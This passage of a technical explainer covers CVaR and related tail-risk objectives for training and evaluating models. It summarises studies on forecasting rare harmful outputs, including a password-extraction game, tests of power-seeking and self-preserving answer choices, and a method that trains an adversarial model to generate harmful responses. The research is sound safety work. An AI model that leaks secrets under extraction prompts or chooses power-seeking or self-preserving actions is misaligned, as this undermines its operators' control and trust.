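Extrapolation requires losses that vary. If an evaluation records only whether each response was harmful, and none was, there are no excesses to fit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability p that a response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that always seems to produce a refusal may still have a p of one in 10,000.

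The method converts p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, for an n much larger than the evaluation set. This is a forecast of VaR at α = 1/n rather than CVaR. The straight line corresponds to an exponential tail (ξ = 0) in the score.

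If the line gives p = 0.0001% for the one-in-100 prompt and p = 0.01% for the one-in-1,000 prompt, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast for p is then 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

Small failure probabilities can also add up across many prompts. If a model answers 100,000 prompts once each, with a one in 100,000 chance of failure on each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous.

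They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. To save compute, most tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

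In another test, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one. A developer would mostly need forecasts in such cases.

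The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, and both drew on the same kinds of prompts. Real users may change their behaviour after release, and attackers can adapt their prompts to the model.

### Why forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast error has several sources:

- Chance affects which prompts are in the evaluation set. With a line through the ten highest scores, this tends to make the forecast too high.
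- The true tail may curve away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.
- The evaluation set may lack a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. The forecast is then too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The score measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the true value for 2,050 others, though they chose this example because its error was large.

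Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. One likely reason is that another model generated all their prompts about a given substance from the same instruction, whereas real conversations vary far more. Forecasts based on uniform test prompts may therefore look more reliable than they would be in use.

### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Each step of forecastability training randomly splits a set of training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. The step then forecasts the highest deployment scores from the small set and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

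A model could become more predictable by failing more often. In an early run, forecast error fell, but the highest probability of failure on held-out data rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's gradient only when following it would lower that prompt's risk. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The main language-model test is a password game. The system prompt contains a secret password and tells the model not to reveal it, while user prompts try to extract it. About 0.3% of the user prompts are much more effective than the others. A set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment with 891 prompts usually contains at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

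| | Reduction in the highest held-out leak probability | Reduction in squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk minimisation | about 40 orders of magnitude | less than 6-fold |
| Forecastability training | about 40 orders of magnitude | about 60-fold |

Lowering the worst risk therefore does not necessarily make it predictable. For instance, if training shrinks all scores by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast can still miss the worst prompts.

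The direct method in this comparison minimised the average log-probability of a leak over all training prompts, which is a form of average training rather than CVaR training. The experiment therefore does not show how well one could forecast the deep tail of a CVaR-trained model.

A more accurate forecast has little practical value in the game itself because the leak probabilities are so low, but it would matter more for a failure that training cannot remove so completely. The effect on ordinary behaviour may be the more useful difference. After direct minimisation, the models answered normally on at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts, compared with 14 to 16 after forecastability training and 15 before any training.

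The forecast advantage did not appear in every setting. In a grid-based navigation game with rare, trap-filled layouts, both methods reduced the squared error about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. Forecastability training did better only after a further correction to both methods' forecasts, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the other method.

Part of the improvement can also come from narrowing the spread of scores, which leaves less room for error. In a later version of the password game, forecastability training reduced the squared error 185-fold, but the forecast was worse than before training when adjusted for the narrower spread. Schwarzer and Niekum still count the smaller error as a real gain, but they also developed a version of the training that limits how much the scores narrow and how much the model changes.

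On the toxic WildChat prompts, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. But each of the 40 sets had at least one prompt whose risk rose, in the worst case about tenfold.

### Producing rare failures on purpose

Extrapolation avoids the need to observe rare failures, but training can also include a search for them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model produces fewer bad responses as it improves, so training has fewer chances to reduce their probability directly. Tail training on the model's own responses has the same problem, because it can only select the worst of the responses the model produced.

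Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to produce low-scoring responses that the main model might plausibly give. The main model is trained to raise the average reward on its own responses while lowering the probability of the bad ones from the second model. As the main model improves, the second one keeps adapting to the failures that remain.

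The benefit can be large if the second model produces the failure. Suppose the main model gives a certain bad response once in a million attempts, and the second model gives it once in 100. On average, 100,000 responses from the main model would include it 0.1 times, while the same number of responses from the second model would include it 1,000 times.

Zhao and colleagues first used a single prompt and responses of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad response. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

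Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 varied prompts. RePULSe balanced high average reward and few bad responses better than the alternatives did, mainly where bad responses were already rare. All methods used the same number of sampled responses, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often. One of the alternatives took its bad responses from the main model. Zhao and colleagues regard Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF as close to a variant of that method, but did not test CVaR training directly.

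These evaluations used 50,000 responses for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger one, too few to measure a failure rate of one in a million. The two-token experiment avoids this limit, but it is far simpler than real use.

RePULSe also depends on the second model finding the relevant failures. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the original model is already well trained, because it then produces few bad examples to learn from. The method searches for bad responses to the prompts it receives, not for new dangerous prompts, so it won't add a rare kind of request that is missing from the training data. A capable second model would also be a hazard if someone stole or released it, since its purpose is to produce harmful responses.

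## Protecting average performance and choosing the tail fraction

CVaR does not change when a model improves on cases outside the tail. On the ten prompts from the first section, CVaR at α = 0.2 depends only on the losses of 16 and 8. If the other eight losses all fell to 0, the mean would drop from 4 to 2.4. If they all rose to 8, the mean would be 8.8. CVaR would be 12 in both cases. A developer who also cares about ordinary prompts needs an objective that scores the first outcome as better than the second.

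### Mixing CVaR with the mean

The simplest remedy is a weighted average of the two:

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR at α

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1, unrelated to the λ that set the strength of TFFT's penalty. The mixture is average training at λ = 0 and pure CVaR at λ = 1. For the ten prompts at α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, its value is 8.

Compared with average training, the mixture multiplies the weight of each case outside the tail by 1 − λ and the weight of each case inside it by 1 − λ + λ/α. In the example, these factors are 0.5 and 3. So α determines how many cases get extra weight, and λ determines how much weight the others keep. At λ = 0.5, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor for tail cases from 5.5 to 50.5, while cases outside the tail still keep half their weight.

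Adjusting λ cannot make up for a badly chosen α. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, only C did well on the rarest 1% of prompts. At α = 0.1, the mixture selects B for almost every λ and never selects C. At α = 0.01, it selects A when λ is below about 0.15 and C when λ is higher, and it never selects B.

A small λ can lower CVaR noticeably while raising the mean only slightly. In the example of a model with one adjustable number θ, average training ended at θ = 0.1 and tail training at θ = 0.5. Training on the mixture ends at θ = 0.1 + 0.9λ, up to a maximum of 0.5. At λ = 0.11, θ is 0.2, which lowers CVaR from 0.81 to 0.64 and raises the mean from 0.09 to 0.10. Every λ above 0.44 gives the same result as pure CVaR.

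If training finds the exact minimum each time, raising λ never improves the mean and never worsens CVaR at the chosen α. To see why, suppose that training at λ₁ gives a mean of m₁ and a CVaR of C₁, and that training at a higher λ₂ gives m₂ and C₂. Each model has the lowest mixture at its own λ, so

(1 − λ₁)(m₂ − m₁) + λ₁(C₂ − C₁) ≥ 0

(1 − λ₂)(m₂ − m₁) + λ₂(C₂ − C₁) ≤ 0

If we multiply the first line by λ₂ and the second by λ₁, then subtract, the CVaR terms cancel and leave (λ₂ − λ₁)(m₂ − m₁) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ > λ₁, it follows that m₂ ≥ m₁. If we instead multiply by 1 − λ₂ and 1 − λ₁, the means cancel and leave (λ₁ − λ₂)(C₂ − C₁) ≥ 0, so C₂ ≤ C₁.

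Lowering α has no such guarantee, so λ is the more predictable setting. In an earlier example, lowering α reduced the mean from 5.04 to 1.52.

The mixture also limits how much the mean loss can rise compared with average training. The rise is at most λσ√((1 − α)/α), which is λ times the limit for pure CVaR. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.3 standard deviations instead of 3. Any rise in the mean must also come with a fall in CVaR at least (1 − λ)/λ times as large, which is nine times at λ = 0.1. Like the earlier guarantees, these bounds hold only for exact minima on the training data.

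### Risk-averse sampling from image generators

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) applies the mixture to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The method steers these steps without changing the model, so a developer can choose α and λ when using the model. As in TFFT, a penalty keeps the results close to the original model's, and a search finds the threshold t in advance.

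They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards. One was compressibility, which is the file size after compression with its sign flipped, and the other was a predicted aesthetic rating. They steered the model in two ways:

- The candidate sampler generates 20 options for the next step of each image and picks one at random, favouring those with a low predicted cost.
- The population sampler develops 32 images side by side, and from time to time copies the promising ones and drops the others.

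All the image experiments used pure CVaR (λ = 1) at α = 0.2. The tail is the lowest-scoring fifth of images for a single prompt, so this is CVaR at the response level. Higher values in the table are better.

| Reward, prompt and sampler | Mean, average objective | Mean, CVaR objective | Lowest fifth, average objective | Lowest fifth, CVaR objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility, cat, candidate | −73.0 | −67.1 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
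| Compressibility, dog, candidate | −71.3 | −59.8 | −90.6 | −71.2 |
| Compressibility, rabbit, candidate | −82.1 | −68.1 | −102.6 | −82.9 |
| Aesthetics, cat, candidate | 5.92 | 5.93 | 5.52 | 5.53 |
| Aesthetics, dog, candidate | 5.57 | 5.58 | 5.10 | 5.13 |
| Aesthetics, rabbit, candidate | 5.82 | 5.84 | 5.42 | 5.44 |
| Compressibility, cat, population | −60.0 | −64.5 | −74.6 | −73.6 |
| Compressibility, cat, population without corrections | −75.5 | −67.4 | −89.2 | −76.3 |

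With the candidate sampler, the CVaR objective improved both the mean and the tail in all six comparisons, although the gains in aesthetics were tiny. With the population sampler, it lowered the mean by 4.5, almost five times the standard error of the difference, and improved the tail by only 1.0, about one standard error. Based on these two figures alone, a developer would prefer the CVaR version only if λ were above 0.82.

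The lower mean is consistent with the weakness of pure CVaR described above. Every reduction in cost makes an image more likely when the sampler steers on the average, but steering on CVaR treats all images with a cost below t the same, as TFFT's substitute reward does. Liang and Yu note that this can leave many images with moderate costs just below t.

The last row of the table, where CVaR scores better on both measures, comes from a weaker sampler. It left out two corrections, one to the weights at the start and one that uses the true cost of the finished images. Both objectives gave worse results without them, but the average objective's mean fell by 15.5 and the CVaR objective's by only 2.9, which is why CVaR came out ahead.

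Inexact sampling may also explain some of the candidate sampler's improvement in the mean. Another possible explanation, as with risk-averse RLHF, is that the CVaR version moved further from the original model, because at α = 0.2 each unit of cost above the threshold counts five times as much. The image experiments used only one penalty strength for each reward, so they do not show whether stronger steering on the average would have worked equally well.

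Liang and Yu varied λ only on artificial data. CVaR of the cost was 1.35 at λ = 0, 1.19 at 0.25, 1.12 at 0.5 and 1.03 at 1, so about half of the improvement came from raising λ from 0 to 0.25. They do not report the mean for each λ, so the effect of the intermediate settings on average performance is unknown.

### Measuring each case against an existing system

A developer replacing a system often wants to avoid making any sizeable group of cases worse. One way is to take CVaR over the change in loss. The developer subtracts the old system's loss from the new one's for each case, then averages the worst fraction α of these changes.

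If this baseline-relative CVaR is negative, the new system has a lower mean loss than the old one on the same distribution, and a lower CVaR at the same α. The mean loss falls because the mean change in loss cannot exceed the CVaR of the changes. The CVaR falls because the new loss is the old loss plus the change, so by subadditivity the new CVaR is at most the old CVaR plus the CVaR of the changes.

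The measure can also reveal harm that the mean and ordinary CVaR both miss. Suppose a new model lowers the loss on one of the ten prompts from 16 to 6 but raises the loss on two others from 1 to 4. The mean falls from 4 to 3.6 and CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 12 to 7, but the baseline-relative CVaR is +3. A model that instead lowers every loss by 0.5 has a baseline-relative CVaR of −0.5, although its ordinary CVaR is 11.5 rather than 7.

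*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to improve heuristics, programs that make quick decisions without searching for the best solution. A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote candidate programs, and each program's score guided the next attempts. The method selects programs rather than training a model, so its results don't show whether gradient training could reach the same objective.

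In the main test, requests for computing time arrive one by one, and the program must accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival until capacity is full. Karimi and colleagues set α = 0.05, ran five searches per objective on two days of real request data, and tested on five later days. Cost percentages are relative to the baseline's average, and a negative change is an improvement.

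| Program | Average improvement in cost | Cases worse than the baseline | Average change over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by mean change | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Selected by VaR of the change | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| Selected by CVaR of the change | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |
| Designed by humans | 6.2% | none observed | −2.4% |

Selecting by CVaR gave twice the average improvement of the human-designed program, but introduced very rare regressions. The average improvement was also less than half of what selecting by the mean could achieve. A negative CVaR guarantees a better average than the baseline's, but not the best possible average.

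Programs selected by the mean reject many low-value requests early to save capacity for better ones, but that capacity goes unused when few requests follow. Programs selected by CVaR make fewer of these early rejections.

On two other tasks, selecting by CVaR improved the average more than selecting by the mean did. For placing servers near their users, the average improvement was 7.8% with CVaR and 4.7% with the mean. An exhaustive search for the best mean would have done at least as well as CVaR on the data it used, so the likely explanations are an incomplete search or poor transfer to new cases.

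### Checking the guarantee on new cases

The guarantee requires a negative CVaR over the full distribution. A sample may lack the worst regressions, so Karimi and colleagues tested each finished program on about 28,000 new cases and calculated an upper confidence bound on its CVaR. The 99% confidence bound is calculated as if 0.9% of cases, nearly a fifth of a 5% tail, had the largest possible regression. A negative bound is much easier to achieve if the program can compare its solution with the baseline's and return the better one, since the largest possible regression is then zero.

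Across seven tasks, 24 of 35 programs passed this check. On one packing task, none of the five programs passed, although their average performance improved. The certificate also covers only the distribution that supplied the test cases.

A negative value is impossible if the old system already has the lowest possible loss on at least a fraction α of cases. The new system cannot improve on those cases, so the worst changes average zero or more. The researchers excluded a scheduling task because the baseline was provably optimal on 35.5% of cases. The same problem rules out most right-or-wrong scores for language models. For example, if the old model never fails on 90% of prompts, a negative value is impossible at α = 0.05.

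If two identical models each sample one response per prompt, one will do worse than the other on some prompts by chance, which makes the baseline-relative CVaR positive. Averaging several responses per prompt before subtracting reduces this effect.

### A comparison of three tail fractions

*CVaR-RMD* (Cui and Niu, 2026) also uses CVaR to select programs written by a language model, here GPT-4o. The programs pack items into bins, plan vehicle routes and schedule jobs. The search ranks programs by the CVaR of their losses and uses the mean loss only to break ties. Each loss is the gap between a program's result and a reference value, divided by that value. For packing, the reference is a theoretical lower bound. For routing and scheduling, it is the result of a standard heuristic, so the measure resembles a baseline-relative CVaR on those two tasks.

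The table shows averages over the three tasks and 15 searches. A failure is a crash, a timeout or an invalid solution, and counts as a loss of 25. The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same search budget.

| Ranking | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 1) | 6.47 | 10.06 | 2.3% |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 6.48 | 9.87 | 1.8% |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 6.45 | 9.50 | 1.4% |
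| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 6.57 | 9.56 | 1.5% |
| Highest loss (α near 0) | 6.61 | 9.62 | 1.3% |

Lowering the tail fraction from 0.2 to 0.1 improved all three measures. Lowering it further to 0.05 raised the mean loss by 0.12, about two to three times its standard deviation between searches, and brought no visible benefit. The failure rate was 1.5% at 0.05 and 1.4% at 0.1, although Cui and Niu write that 0.05 suppresses rare failures more strongly. They do not report CVaR at 0.05 for these three settings, so the narrower tail may have improved that measure.

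Compared with programs selected by the mean, those selected at α = 0.1 also reduced CVaR at 0.2 by 4–5% and CVaR at 0.05 by 6–7%, depending on the task. Modest differences between the α used for selection and the α used for evaluation mattered little here.

The amount of data in the tail mattered more. Each round tested programs on 64 cases, or 6.4 tail cases at α = 0.1, and added the results to those from earlier rounds. With 32 cases per round, CVaR rose from 9.50 to 9.91, removing about three quarters of the advantage over ranking by the mean. Without the results from earlier rounds, CVaR rose to 10.22, which is worse than the result from ranking by the mean.

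### Objectives that weight losses gradually

CVaR gives full weight to a loss just inside the tail and none to a loss just outside it. Spectral risk measures can increase the weight gradually instead. They average the losses with weights that never decrease from the lowest loss to the highest. CVaR is the special case with zero weight up to the threshold and equal weight beyond it, and the mixture of mean and CVaR has two levels of weight. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, restate the known result that every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions.

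A common choice is an exponential curve. If u is a loss's rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, its weight relative to average training is

c e^(−c(1 − u)) / (1 − e^(−c))

A larger c concentrates more weight on the highest losses.

The tilted loss, also called entropic risk, bases the weights on the size of each loss and not on its rank:

(1/k) log E[e^(kL)]

The gradient of the tilted loss weights each example in proportion to e^(kL), where L is the example's loss. The tilted loss approaches the mean loss as k goes to 0 and the highest loss as k grows. Like CVaR, it is a worst case over reweightings of the data, but it uses a KL penalty on the reweighting instead of CVaR's fixed cap of 1/α.

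The table shows how these objectives distribute the weight among the ten prompts.

| Objective | Loss of 16 | Loss of 8 | Loss of 4 | Other seven | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 8 |
| Exponential spectral risk, c = 5 | 40% | 24% | 15% | 22% | 9.3 |
| Tilted loss, k = 0.1 | 29% | 13% | 9% | 49% | 5.3 |

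Unlike pure CVaR, the last three objectives all improve when any prompt's loss falls. They differ most in their response to extreme losses. If a labelling error turned the loss of 16 into 160, that prompt's weight would still be 40% in the spectral risk but would exceed 99.99% in the tilted loss. The effect of k also depends on the scale of the losses, so a developer who rescales them has to choose k again.

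The tilted loss has the advantage of needing no ranking or threshold. A spectral risk requires each loss's rank in the whole distribution, which changes during training. Holland and Haress estimate this rank at each step by fitting a simple curve to the losses on an extra sample.

They compared this method with average training on several classification datasets, with c = 1. The method made fewer classification errors on every dataset, but average training reached a lower spectral risk on some. The experiment is weak evidence about protecting a narrow tail, because the weights at c = 1 range only from 0.58 to 1.58 times their usual value and the step sizes were fixed in advance.

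### Choosing α

No formula gives the best α, but three checks narrow the range before any training run:

1. Find the smallest subgroup that needs protection. CVaR limits this group's average loss only if α is no larger than its share of the data.
2. Multiply α by the batch size. If the result is only two or three examples, use larger batches, carry information over from earlier batches, or choose a larger α.
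3. Inspect a sample of the highest-loss examples by hand and estimate what fraction ε of the whole dataset is faulty. Errors can make up as much as ε/α of the tail.

Suppose the smallest subgroup makes up 5% of the data, the batch size is 256, and 0.5% of labels are wrong. Then α = 0.05 is a reasonable starting point, because each batch contains about 13 tail examples and mislabeled examples make up at most a tenth of the tail.

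If the smallest subgroup makes up only 1% of the data, an α of 0.01 leaves 2.6 tail examples per batch, and half of the tail may be label errors. The developer would do better to correct labels and enlarge the batches first. If the subgroup is known, collecting more examples of it or training on its average loss is more direct than lowering α. With a larger α, the developer has to measure the subgroup's loss separately.

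Choosing among the remaining candidates requires training at several values of α, for example 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, with more than one run for each. The mean and CVaR at several evaluation levels, measured on held-out data, can then be plotted against the training α. At least one evaluation level should be narrower than the smallest training α, because a model can improve at its training α and get worse on rarer cases, as model B did compared with A. The held-out set must be large enough for the narrowest level, since with 2,000 prompts, CVaR at 0.01 is estimated from only 20 of them.

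It helps to decide in advance how much the mean loss may increase, and then to choose the model within that limit that has the lowest CVaR at the level that matters for the application. If the results for two values of α differ by no more than the variation between runs, the larger value is safer because it uses more examples and is less sensitive to errors. If every useful α raises the mean loss too much, the comparison can be repeated with a smaller λ.

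The chosen model then needs a final test on data not used to choose it. Picking the lowest of several noisy CVaR estimates favours models that did well on the held-out set partly by chance, and this effect grows as the evaluation tail narrows.
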